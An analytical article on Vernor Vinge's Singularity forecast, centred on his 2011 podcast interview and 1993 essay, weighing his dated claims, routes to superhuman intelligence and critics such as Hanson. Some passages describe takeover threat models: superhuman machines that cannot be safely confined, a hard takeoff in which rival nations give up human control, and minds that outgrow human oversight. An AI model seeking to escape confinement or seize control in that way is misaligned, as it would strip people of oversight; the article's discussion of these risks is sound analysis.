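# Vernor Vinge's 2011 Singularity 1 on 1 Interview and His Forecast of Superhuman Intelligence by 2030

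## The 2011 interview and what is known of its content

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction novelist who popularised the idea of a technological Singularity. He used the term for the arrival, through technology, of greater-than-human intelligence, after which humans can no longer predict events. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. On 16 April 2011 the podcaster Nikola Danaylov published an interview with Vinge, a little over an hour long, titled "We Can Surpass the Wildest Dreams of Optimism".

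Danaylov (2011) outlines Vinge's career in *Vernor Vinge*, the post that carries the recording: more than thirty years of teaching mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, the 1981 novella *True Names*, and Hugo Awards for novels such as *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). Vinge died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), more than six years before the end of his forecast window. He did not count himself among the people building AI. Vinge (2010) predicted in his notes for a talk to an AI conference in July 2010 that "we (I mean, you!)" would achieve everything AI optimists had hoped for.

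Danaylov's podcast was then called Singularity 1 on 1, and he signed his posts "Socrates". When he was a guest on another show, TechEmergence (2016), the host introduced him by saying he had interviewed more futurists than anyone else the host knew, including Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, the author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

### The Singularity and superhuman intelligence

Vinge defines the Singularity by a cause and an effect. The cause is superhuman intelligence, meaning an intellect, whether machine or enhanced human, that surpasses people in every intellectual and creative respect. In the 2010 notes, Vinge wrote that we can "create (or become)" such creatures. The phrase "or become" allows for intelligence amplification, which means raising human intellect by coupling people closely to computers, so a Singularity could happen without any machine that thinks on its own. Because the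 definition requires superiority in every respect, a program that beats all grandmasters at chess or writes better code than any engineer doesn't meet it as long as people are still better at something else that takes intellect or imagination.

The world after the Singularity would make no sense to ordinary humans. Vinge explained this with a thought experiment in a March 2012 podcast interview, which Lightspeed magazine reprinted as *Vernor Vinge*. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the present, someone could explain our world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Past inventions had consequences that people failed to foresee but could understand once they happened, as Twain would. If minds greater than ours existed, we would be as unable to understand the world as the goldfish is.

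A friend of Vinge's in robotics objected that the change would be perfectly intelligible to anyone whose own intelligence was rising too, and said he intended to be one of them. Vinge accepted the point and said the post-Singularity world would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me", meaning people whose intelligence had not risen.

Vinge borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, in narrower senses than many readers assume. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained that a mathematical singularity is a place where some property of regularity breaks down, and that nothing need become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change so profoundly that what lies beyond is harder to know than what came before. Neither sense requires technology to improve infinitely fast, so the objection that no real growth continues forever does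 not refute him.

Other writers use "singularity" differently. A reference page on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality, follows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in sorting the uses into three schools. Kurzweil's is about accelerating change, Good's is about an intelligence explosion, and Vinge's is about an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole past which an outsider cannot see. These differences affect how one scores a forecast. Several decades of very fast technical progress might count as a singularity in the accelerating-change sense, but they would count in Vinge's sense only if they produced something smarter than people.

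### Where the term came from

The earliest use of "singularity" that Vinge found was in a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann by his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. Vinge (1993) quotes the tribute in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay that contains the forecast. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

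Von Neumann's idea sounds very close to Vinge's, but Vinge distinguished the two. He thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress that becomes so advanced that nobody can know what follows. Vinge attributed the unknowability to the creation of superhuman intelligence. In a 2001 magazine interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he called it fundamental that "technology creates something that is smarter than human". He had written in 1993 that without this, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

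The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

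The first two steps are hard to dispute, since the second follows from the definition, so the argument depends mainly on the third. An explosion requires each generation of machines to find the next improvement about as easy as the last one, or easier. If each gain in intelligence takes much more design effort than the one before, intelligence still rises, but more slowly. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, without arguing the point further.

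Vinge was less sure, and in the 2005 talk he offered a half-joking law under which the Singularity would fail. Under this law, the best that software can do grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of hardware adds the same fixed amount. Even exponential growth in computing would then produce only linear gains, and large software projects would start to fail.

Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. The error is only weak evidence against his mechanism, which does not depend on when the first such machine appears, but it shows that a person can have a clear account of how something would happen and still be wrong about when.

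*17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, a list on Danaylov's Singularity Weblog, says that Good greatly influenced Vinge but never used the word "singularity". Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of runaway machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In the 1993 essay, he argued that people could no more use such a machine as a tool than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can use a person as one.

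In 1982, Vinge first linked the term "singularity" to superhuman AI, on a panel at an AI conference with the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the novelists Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan. He argued that human-level AI would shake the world and that what came after superhuman intelligence would be fundamentally unintelligible. He may have thought of the comparison with a black hole, which lets out very little information, while he was speaking. The evidence for this first use is his own memory, which he qualified with "I think" in an interview that Lightspeed reprinted. He said that the idea of superhuman AI went back at least to the 1950s and that he had added only the term on that panel.

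In January 1983, the popular science magazine *Omni* published a piece of about 900 words by Vinge. He calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and it is the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Vinge wrote that we will soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that human history will then have reached "a kind of singularity".

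Much of the passage argues that realistic stories about an interstellar future had become impossible to write, because the world would pass beyond the writer's understanding long before then. An author who wanted a setting more than a century ahead had to include a nuclear war in the intervening years, which would hold back technology enough to keep the world intelligible. The passage gives no date beyond "soon". The forecast window first appeared in the 1993 essay.

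### The interview of 16 April 2011

When the two men talked in the spring of 2011, Vinge was finishing *The Children of the Sky*, a sequel to *A Fire Upon the Deep* that the publisher planned to release that October. Because he took his own forecast seriously, he set the novels in a galaxy divided into zones, in some of which superhuman intelligence is impossible. He told his Lightspeed interviewers that he had invented the zones to get around the limits that the Singularity places on science fiction writers, and he called the assumption magical.

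According to Danaylov's list of topics, he and Vinge discussed Vinge's childhood, how he came to science fiction, his wish to understand the universe, and his favorite books and authors. They also discussed his definition of the Singularity and the story behind the term, the 1993 paper, the major milestones on the way, and "our chances to survive such an unprecedented event". The last two topics matter most for the forecast. Milestones would help one check whether the world is on schedule, and the question about survival shows that they discussed the possibility of a bad outcome, despite the interview's cheerful title. The list does not mention the year 2030. The date probably came up when they discussed the 1993 paper, but that is a guess based on the topic.

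The post offers the interview as audio and video. Nobody appears to have published a transcript or detailed notes, so the evidence for Vinge's position at the time has to come from other dated statements.

In his July 2010 notes, nine months before the interview, Vinge reaffirmed his 2005–2030 window. In July 2012, fifteen months after the Singularity 1 on 1 interview, John Moravec of the website Education Futures interviewed him, and Danaylov relayed that interview to his readers. *The Singularity and Schools* (Socrates, 2012) quotes Vinge as saying "I'm still where I was in my 1993 essay" and repeating his earlier definition. The post also paraphrases him as still believing that the Singularity could come by 2030. He very probably held the same view in April 2011, but these sources don't establish what he said in the interview that month.

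Even a complete transcript would settle only some questions. An interview is good evidence of what a person believed on a given date and what he chose to stress, and a follow-up question can draw out a doubt that a prepared lecture leaves out. But an interview is poor evidence that the belief was well founded, because a sincere forecast can be wrong, and Good was presumably sincere in his forecast for the twentieth century.

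Danaylov, the host, was enthusiastic about the Singularity. In a May 2012 post, he wrote that anyone who takes the long view of the future is already writing about it, and must justify not doing so if they aren't. A host with that outlook may ask excellent questions about what the Singularity would be like but press less hard on whether it will happen. The quality of the forecast depends on the argument Vinge gave for it and on what AI systems have done since.

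### The title

The heading of Danaylov's post, "We Can Surpass the Wildest Dreams of Optimism," has no quotation marks. It may quote Vinge or be Danaylov's own summary of the mood, so it is safest to treat it as the host's heading.

Vinge expressed similar ideas elsewhere, in less optimistic terms than the title. In the 1993 essay, he supposes that we could attain "our most extravagant hopes" and says that the philosophical problems become intimidating even in that best case. In 2005, after comparing the term "singularity" with its uses in mathematics and physics, he added a third meaning, with a smiley, "The apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism". In March 2012, talking about very long lives, he said that people could now discuss with some realism getting what humans have always wanted, and that this pushes optimism to a point where it reasonably makes people nervous. If the title reflects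 the same line of thought, surpassing the dreams of optimism means reaching an outcome that optimists had not imagined and might not find comfortable.

"We" is also ambiguous. It could mean the people who build superhuman minds or the people who become them, and Vinge's definition covers both. In 1993 he preferred the second, saying the best he could ask for was that humans would become their own successors.

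The word "can" in the title states a possibility rather than a prediction. The title gives no year or probability, and it would remain true even if people had the means to surpass every hope but wasted them or destroyed themselves first. In 1993, Vinge gave a range of years ending in 2030 and wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived outside it. If it has not arrived by the end of 2030, that forecast will have failed, but this would not make the title false.

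## The 1993 essay: the forecast and the argument for it

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for Vision-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. The organizers wanted speculative ideas about the distant future, and the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), include a proposal for colonizing the Milky Way. The four invited keynote speakers included Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose estimates of the brain's computing power matter to Vinge's argument.

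### The dates

Vinge predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. He said the human era would end "shortly after", but gave no figure for how long. He also wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

The first claim appears in the abstract. In the body of the essay, Vinge went further and wrote that he believed superhuman intelligence itself, not only the means to create it, would come within thirty years. So he expected it by 2023 but would not have been surprised to wait until 2030.

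Vinge named fixed years, 2005 and 2030, to avoid an ambiguity in earlier forecasts. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A forecast of "within thirty years" never expires if people keep repeating it, because the deadline moves forward each time.

Later research gave Platt some support. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found evidence for the old joke that it is always 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong later re-plotted an edited version of the data for AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* and found that most groups of forecasters still favored dates 10 to 25 years ahead. Vinge's window ran from 12 to 37 years ahead, with a midpoint of about 24 years. His dates were therefore fairly typical of such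 forecasts, though that doesn't make them wrong.

Vinge didn't say what probability he meant by "surprised." One person might be surprised by anything with less than a 30% chance, and another only by something with less than a 5% chance. He also didn't say whether he thought an early arrival was more or less likely than a late one. Read strictly, the sentence about surprise concerns only when the event happens, so it would not be contradicted if the event never happened. But in the sentence just before it, Vinge says he believes the event will happen, so the two sentences together do rule that out.

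### Four routes

Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- People might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

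The number of routes made him more confident, because any one of them would be enough. But in 1993 he wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and in a later note he added that the fourth does too, indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, progress on all four would slow.

Vinge wanted people to take the second and third routes as seriously as the first, which is the one most people think of when they imagine superhuman intelligence. He grouped those two under intelligence amplification. He said it was already happening, mostly without its developers noticing, because every improvement in people's access to information raises their intelligence in some sense. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get a top score on any written intelligence test.

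He also thought intelligence amplification was very likely an easier way to superhumanity than pure AI. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on human abilities should be easier than first understanding them and then building a machine that has them all. This is a reasonable argument for starting from humans, but it doesn't show that amplification can go far enough to reach superhuman intelligence. A person with a better computer still relies partly on a human brain, which may limit what the two can do together.

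The projects he recommended were mostly modest. He wanted programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving advice, software that helps a group work better than its best member, and chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest of all and might bring about the Singularity before anything else did. More speculatively, he discussed direct links to the brain. Even a connection of 100 bits per second would help stroke victims, but one of about a million bits per second through the optic nerve would require placing a huge web of electrodes very precisely.

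Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification was clearly safer than AI, but he concluded that he couldn't say so. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have made humans see competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

### From hardware to runaway improvement

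Vinge wrote that he based his forecast "largely" on the trend in computer hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. A slightly changed version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), appeared in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* that winter. It omits the word "largely".

To turn the trend into a date, Vinge needed to know how far computers were from matching the brain. In August 1992, the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation had held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, where participants disagreed widely about the size of this gap. One minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe,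 in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion.

Vinge did not convert these gaps into dates, and he gave no growth rate from which to do so. As an illustration, if capacity doubled every 18 months, a thousandfold gap would close in about 15 years (10 doublings) and a ten-billionfold gap in about 50 years (33 doublings).

| Opinion at the workshop | Distance from the brain in 1992 | Doublings | Hardware matches the brain |
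|---|---|---|---|
| First minority | Up to 1,000-fold | About 10 | By about 2007 (illustrative) |
| Majority | 10 to 40 years | About 7 to 27 | 2002 to 2032 |
| Second minority | Up to 10-billion-fold | About 33 | By about 2042 (illustrative) |

The years 2007 and 2042, like the doublings, come from the assumed rate and not from Vinge or the workshop. If capacity doubled every two years instead, the years would be about 2012 and 2058.

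The majority's range of 2002 to 2032 is very close to Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, though he didn't say that he derived one from the other. He expected the software to be tricky and to involve many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. His forecast for this route therefore requires hardware to match the brain well before 2030. The majority's estimate doesn't support that assumption, because it allows the match to come as late as 2032.

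Vinge said little in the essay about how anyone would write the software. At a symposium panel, the moderator asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied that perhaps "the word design has to be weakened". He said developers of the largest systems were already letting their tools generate partial solutions, picking out the ones that worked well, and doing more of that. Developers didn't need to understand every step, he said, and nobody would fully understand the result, just as parents don't fully understand their children.

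Moravec supported this with his own experience in robotics, which NASA also records. In the 1970s, programmers wrote computer vision programs by hand and adjusted a few settings at the end. By 1993 they had about a hundred times more computing power, and the best programs learned, using another program to tune several thousand settings. This suggests that better hardware can make the software problem easier, because a search can replace some of the understanding a designer would otherwise need. But this evidence comes from vision and motor control, while Vinge's forecast covers every kind of intellectual work.

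Vinge thought the step from human-level to superhuman machines was small. If people could build a machine equal to a human, there was "little doubt" that they could build a more intelligent one soon afterward. In his experience, most people found the human-level machine harder to believe in. But the philosopher Max More, who debated the point with Vinge in 1998, found human-level AI fairly plausible and superintelligence much more remote.

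The last step is runaway improvement. Vinge adopted Good's idea that intelligent machines would design better ones, and used an analogy with evolution to explain why this improvement would be fast. Natural selection solves problems by trial and error in the real world. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations much faster than humans would bring a similar jump.

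The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did. Hanson thought the timing was the weak point. He granted that superhuman machines might well appear eventually, perhaps over a billion years, but Vinge expected them to appear within decades and transform the world within a few years after that. In a post to the mailing list where the debate continued, Hanson objected that Vinge supported this forecast with an analogy rather than an analysis.

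Hanson took the analogy to mean that faster processors bring faster progress, and he offered two counterexamples. Human progress accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, although brains did not get faster. Computers then became enormously faster during the twentieth century, but the rate of progress, as economists measure it, hardly rose.

The second counterexample is weaker than the first. Twentieth-century computers did calculations for people, who still had to decide what to calculate and how to interpret the results, so human thinking could have held back the whole process. A machine that did all the research would remove that limit. Still, Hanson was right that Vinge had not shown how much faster progress would become, and without an estimate of that, nobody can derive "shortly after" from the analogy.

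### How the forecast could fail

Vinge considered the possibility that the Singularity would never happen. He cited the mathematician Roger Penrose, who argued that human thought involves something no computation can reproduce, and the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer could give all the right answers by following rules and still understand nothing. Vinge wrote that if either was right, we might never see a Singularity. Searle's argument seems less of a threat to the forecast than Vinge suggested, because a machine that understands nothing might still design a better machine.

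The other danger in the 1993 essay was that the brain might be much more powerful than most people thought. In that case, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because machines would not be able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing new hardware. He would therefore not have accepted the illustrative date of 2042, which assumes fifty years of continued growth. The world would have very powerful computers, but none would ever "wake up". People would probably see this as a golden age, but progress would end.

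Ten years later, Vinge decided he had left out the best objection. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) is an anthology reprint of the essay with notes he wrote in 2003. In the notes, he describes a world in which people have all the hardware they need but can't organize it to behave in a superhuman way. Software projects would grow until they were too complex for the engineers to manage, and nobody would learn to teach a machine or grow one the way an embryo grows. He added the half-joking logarithmic law that he repeated in his 2005 talk.

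This is the most serious objection to the forecast, because if it is right, Vinge's conclusion is wrong even if the trend he relied on continues. He had already raised it in his 1998 replies to Hanson's commentators, where he called his own wording of the law "a bungle" because he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

He suggested watching how programmers work. If they kept treating software as ordinary engineering, specifying what the system does, he would bet on failure. If they began to get results by running unpredictable methods borrowed from biology on very powerful hardware, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe as animals. In the original essay he had listed two other signs that it was approaching. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs until it caused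 true technological unemployment, and even the most radical ideas would quickly become commonplace.

### Hard and soft takeoff

In the 2003 notes, Vinge distinguished two speeds at which superhuman intelligence might take control. A hard takeoff lasts a few hundred hours, or roughly two weeks, while a soft takeoff lasts decades and perhaps more than a century. A transition that took five years would fit neither definition.

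A soft takeoff would give people time to experiment and correct their mistakes, but Vinge thought a hard takeoff would be more like an avalanche and very hard to plan for. The most nightmarish version he could think of began with an arms race between two countries, each with a secret project to build a superhuman mind. Decades' worth of spying might take place in the last few hours, and both sides might give up all human control to win.

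In 1998, Vinge told his critics that he expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one. His forecast window covers the arrival of superhuman intelligence, whatever the speed of the transition. The forecast would therefore still be correct if a slow transition, or soft takeoff, began in 2029 and left humans in charge of most things for decades.

### Why Vinge thought nobody could stop it

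Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He argued that a country that bans such advances only makes sure that someone else gets them first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He also doubted that people could safely confine machines with superhuman intelligence.

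The same argument came up in the symposium's panel discussion. Carol Stoker, a NASA researcher, asked whether people really wanted to build machines that would put them out of business within fifty years. Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, answered that there is "a competition to get to this place you don't want to go".

Competition explains why a single country would put itself at a disadvantage by stopping alone. Vinge inferred that all countries together couldn't stop either, but this follows only if they couldn't detect and punish cheating, which he didn't argue. The argument also doesn't support a particular date, since rivals unwilling to risk stopping might still agree to go more slowly, or might find the problem difficult.

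Vinge wrote that humans start the process and can choose starting conditions that make a good outcome more likely. He compared this to an avalanche, since even the largest begins with small things, but added that the right push may not be clear.

### The worst and best outcomes

Vinge asked how bad the world after the Singularity could be and answered, "Well ... pretty bad." Human extinction was one possibility, but he thought it might not be the most frightening. A superhuman civilization would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability and might build them as components. These minds could be the closest thing to people left in the world. Some might do nothing but process signals, while others might seem very human except for a devotion to their task that we would consider a mental illness.

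He contrasted this with a rule he attributed to Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge thought the idea was wonderful but admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it. It is hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it.

In the best outcome Vinge could imagine, humans would become their own successors, and their memory of their origins would soften any injustice. People who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and might even seem to be the masters of godlike slaves. Everyone could live as long as the universe lasts.

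Even this raised puzzles that troubled him. A mind that never grew could not really live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a tape playing in a loop. So it would have to keep growing, and eventually it might outgrow the original person so far that it felt nothing in common with them. It would contain everything that person had been, but it is unclear whether the person would have survived in the sense that matters to people who want to live forever.

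The boundaries between people would also become uncertain. Vinge expected superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. A self might grow to deal with a large problem and shrink again afterward. He wrote that this could be seen as fulfilling old dreams of truly knowing one another, but that it also looks a lot like his worst case.

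He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds with only narrow channels between them. He still thought some kind of ethics would apply, perhaps with rules that distinguish one self from another by the speed of the connection between them. He also believed that much of what people value, including knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost.

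## What Vinge said later about the date, the scenarios and the grounds for optimism

From 2003 to 2018, Vinge gave nearly the same answer each time people asked whether the Singularity was on schedule. In 2003 he added notes to his essay, saying that the window of 2005 to 2030 was still "reasonable". In *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2006 interview that Reason published in May 2007, he said he thought the forecast was on track. He joked that he would stand by the part about nothing happening before 2005.

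### The date and the exception for catastrophes

Vinge kept 2030 as the end date but added a condition. He later told an interviewer, Marshall, in *Time Will Tell*, that he should have said in the 1993 essay that an unrelated disaster, such as a large nuclear war, could derail technical progress. He made the exception explicit in June 2008, in an essay for a special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In the abridged version, in Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), he stood by 2030 "assuming we avoid showstopping catastrophes".

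Vinge stated his forecast most bluntly in an interview in the magazine h+ in spring 2009. Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* quotes him as saying he would "personally be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030". That October, McCauley (2009) asked him the "are we there yet?" question for a science fiction convention in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, and Vinge added the condition that no catastrophe intervened. Vinge (2010) kept the same window for the forecast in his talk to the AI conference that July. He gave the same answer to Ottinger (2011) in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, which was published on 1 August 2011. That was less than four months after the Singularity 1 on 1 podcast, so the interview is the best-dated evidence of what Vinge believed around then.

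The July 2012 interviewer, John Moravec, is not the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose estimates Vinge used. The last statement comes from *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), a short exchange in Think:Act, the magazine of the consulting firm Roland Berger.

| Date | Source | On 2030 | On catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2007 | Reason | Would be surprised if it came later, though it might never come | Named nuclear war as the likeliest obstacle |
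| June 2008 | IEEE Spectrum, in Zorpette and Horgan | Stood by the 1993 claim | Excluded |
| April 2009 | h+, quoted by Boing Boing | Would be surprised if it had not happened by then | Not in the quoted words |
| October 2009 | Norwescon, by McCauley | "On track" | Excluded |
| July 2010 | AI conference talk, by Vinge | Same window | "Most likely non-catastrophic outcome" |
| August 2011 | Tor.com, by Ottinger | Would be surprised if it had not happened by then | Excluded |
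| July 2012 | Education Futures, by John Moravec | Unchanged since 1993; "by 2030" is the interviewer's paraphrase | Not mentioned |
| April 2018 | Think:Act, by Roland Berger | Would be surprised if it had not happened by then, if it is possible at all | Excluded |

The exception for catastrophes makes the forecast conditional. If a nuclear war destroyed industrial civilization in 2028, the absence of a Singularity couldn't fairly be counted against Vinge. But the exception doesn't apply if the software proves too hard to write or the brain is more powerful than people think. If the world gets through 2030 with neither a catastrophe nor superhuman intelligence, the forecast fails.

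In 2018 he also added the condition "if such a development is possible", so his forecast would not be wrong if superhuman intelligence were impossible. This version was also his boldest in one way, because he said only civilization-ending catastrophes could prevent or postpone the Singularity. That excludes the possibility that the Singularity arrives later, say in 2045, simply because it is very difficult to achieve.

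Vinge claims less by calling the Singularity the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome" than by saying he would be surprised if it didn't happen. If it had a 40% chance and four other non-catastrophic futures had 15% each, it would be the most likely of the five, but nobody should be surprised if it didn't happen. In September 2005, Vinge told an audience that it was "not at all a sure thing".

Keeping the same end date also became a bolder position over time. Suppose a forecaster in 1993 gave the window a 90% chance, spread evenly over its 26 years, and gave 10% to a later date or never. By the start of 2018, half the window had passed without a Singularity, which removes 45 of the 90 percentage points. The chance of an arrival by 2030 would then be 45 out of the remaining 55, or about 82%. Such a forecaster would need some evidence of progress to stay at 90%, though Vinge never gave percentages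 and may always have thought the later years likelier.

Vinge (2012) said in *Who’s Afraid of First Movers?* that "half of a good reason" for dating the Singularity was Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, combined with estimates of the brain's power. He called both numbers "highly dubious" and added that nobody had a good idea of the software required.

Vinge's later statements rest on much the same reasoning as his 1993 essay, so they show that he was consistent but don't independently confirm the date. Other people's repetition of his words doesn't confirm it either. Boing Boing and Reason's *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity and the End of Humanity*, for example, both quote the same sentence from h+.

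Many independent experts disagreed with Vinge. In the IEEE Spectrum issue, the roboticist Rodney Brooks strongly suspected that truly intelligent machines would not arrive before 2030. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that the Singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, didn't expect it for a long time, if ever. These opinions had no firmer basis than Vinge's, though. Moore admitted, "I don't know why I feel that way," and Brooks thought the necessary abilities might take 10 years or 100 to develop.

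### Futures without a Singularity

In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told a computing conference not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", but to prepare for several credible scenarios. He offered four: semiconductors might fail everywhere at once and bring down civilization, hardware might stop improving, the Singularity might happen, or computers might let governments enforce the law everywhere. This advice is somewhat at odds with his own forecast, which he based largely on a hardware trend, although he never claimed the Singularity was certain.

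In the Reason interview, he ranked three things that could prevent the Singularity. He thought the most likely was physical disaster, above all a nuclear war between countries that rely on mutually assured destruction. He thought a software failure, in which people never work out how to organize powerful hardware into a mind, was less likely, and that it was less likely still that people had badly underestimated the brain. In his 2003 notes, he had called the software problem the strongest argument against the Singularity, which is compatible with thinking a war more likely.

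Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, explored the software failure for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He called the resulting period the "Age of Failed Dreams". Larger and larger software projects fail until no amount of money can hide the failures. Customers stop wanting faster chips because nobody can use them properly, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law ends, even though chips have not reached a physical limit. Research into new materials also stagnates, partly because it depends on new generations of computers. Vinge imagined that by 2040 elderly nerds would be wandering around retirement homes asking where the Singularity is.

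He then described three ways the next tens of thousands of years might go:

- In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes countries back into nuclear confrontation, and one bad afternoon ends civilization.
- In "The Golden Age", the population declines peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and people have thousands of years to catch up on the discoveries they missed.
- In "The Wheel of Time", civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers.

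According to the foundation's summary of *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), Vinge thought the Wheel of Time was the most probable of the three scenarios. In his own slides, he wrote only that he feared it was much more plausible than the Golden Age.

Vinge worried that humanity has only one civilization to learn from, so it can't find out by trial and error which risks are deadly. He therefore wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, and said that any serious space program must first make launches at least ten times cheaper. He also supported research into longer lives, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to care about the distant future. Even in his Golden Age scenario, he thought humans would eventually become something greater, so a failed forecast for 2030 would not have changed his mind about where humanity was heading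 in the very long run.

### Digital Gaia and the other routes

By 2008 Vinge had expanded his list of routes to superhuman intelligence from four to five. He added digital Gaia, his name for superhuman intelligence arising from vast numbers of networked sensors and embedded processors. He had mentioned the idea only in passing in 1993.

In his 2012 talk he asked the audience to imagine a microprocessor in every manufactured object. Each one could identify itself and its location, and could communicate with others a few meters away and, through them, with any other on the network. Many would have sensors, and some could act on their surroundings. No single device would be especially smart, but once they were all in place, "reality itself would wake up". He guessed that the world was about 5% of the way to having processors in everything.

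Sensors and connections supply data, but Vinge didn't explain what would do the thinking. When Reason asked whether consciousness would simply emerge from more processing power and bigger networks, he said he didn't want to assume so. He thought connecting the parts for the first time would probably take a lot of human genius. On that view, digital Gaia would involve much the same software problem as ordinary AI.

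It was also the route that scared him most. People rely on a dropped pen to fall and a door to still be there when they turn around. He feared that a world full of interacting devices would be about as stable as the financial markets.

Vinge came to take the route that combines people with the Internet more seriously because of crowdsourcing, in which large numbers of volunteers work on a problem online. He admitted that he used to look down on it. Then he saw that some players of the protein-folding game Foldit, with no training in biology, could predict how proteins fold better than molecular biologists could. Volunteers on other projects took about 100 hours to finish an analysis that the organizers had expected to take a year. These results are impressive, but experts had chosen the problems and divided them into pieces that amateurs could do. They show that a crowd can be very fast and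 can contain hidden talent, but not that it can surpass people in every intellectual respect.

Vinge told McCauley in October 2009 that pure AI "has been in eclipse", while networked embedded systems were "going like gangbusters". He added that the supercomputers of the 2010s might produce interesting surprises, and that the route that seemed to lead might change from year to year. By 2012, after IBM's Watson had won the quiz show Jeopardy!, he thought AI was going very well and expected similar successes in other areas of human ability. His remark about an eclipse therefore described the field in 2009 and did not predict that AI would fail.

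Some of these routes would make it hard to tell whether the forecast had come true. Vinge wrote in 2008 that if humanity and its networks became a superhuman being, there might be no clear evidence of it, and people could argue about whether the Singularity had happened. But he didn't want to use this as an excuse. He told Marshall that the Singularity would be "strikingly evident", and that if enthusiasts increasingly claimed it had happened invisibly, they would probably be defending themselves because it hadn't happened.

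### Why more routes made him more confident

In 2010 Vinge called the wide range of projects "one of the strongest arguments for the likelihood of the Singularity". He said there were hundreds of thousands of serious researchers, many of whom didn't know they were contributing, and that watching them felt more like seeing an avalanche than a trend.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the routes can fail separately. Suppose each of the five has a 20% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Now suppose that all five need hardware to keep improving, which has a 50% chance, and that each then has an independent 40% chance of success. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 46%. If all five succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 20%, the same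 as for a single route.

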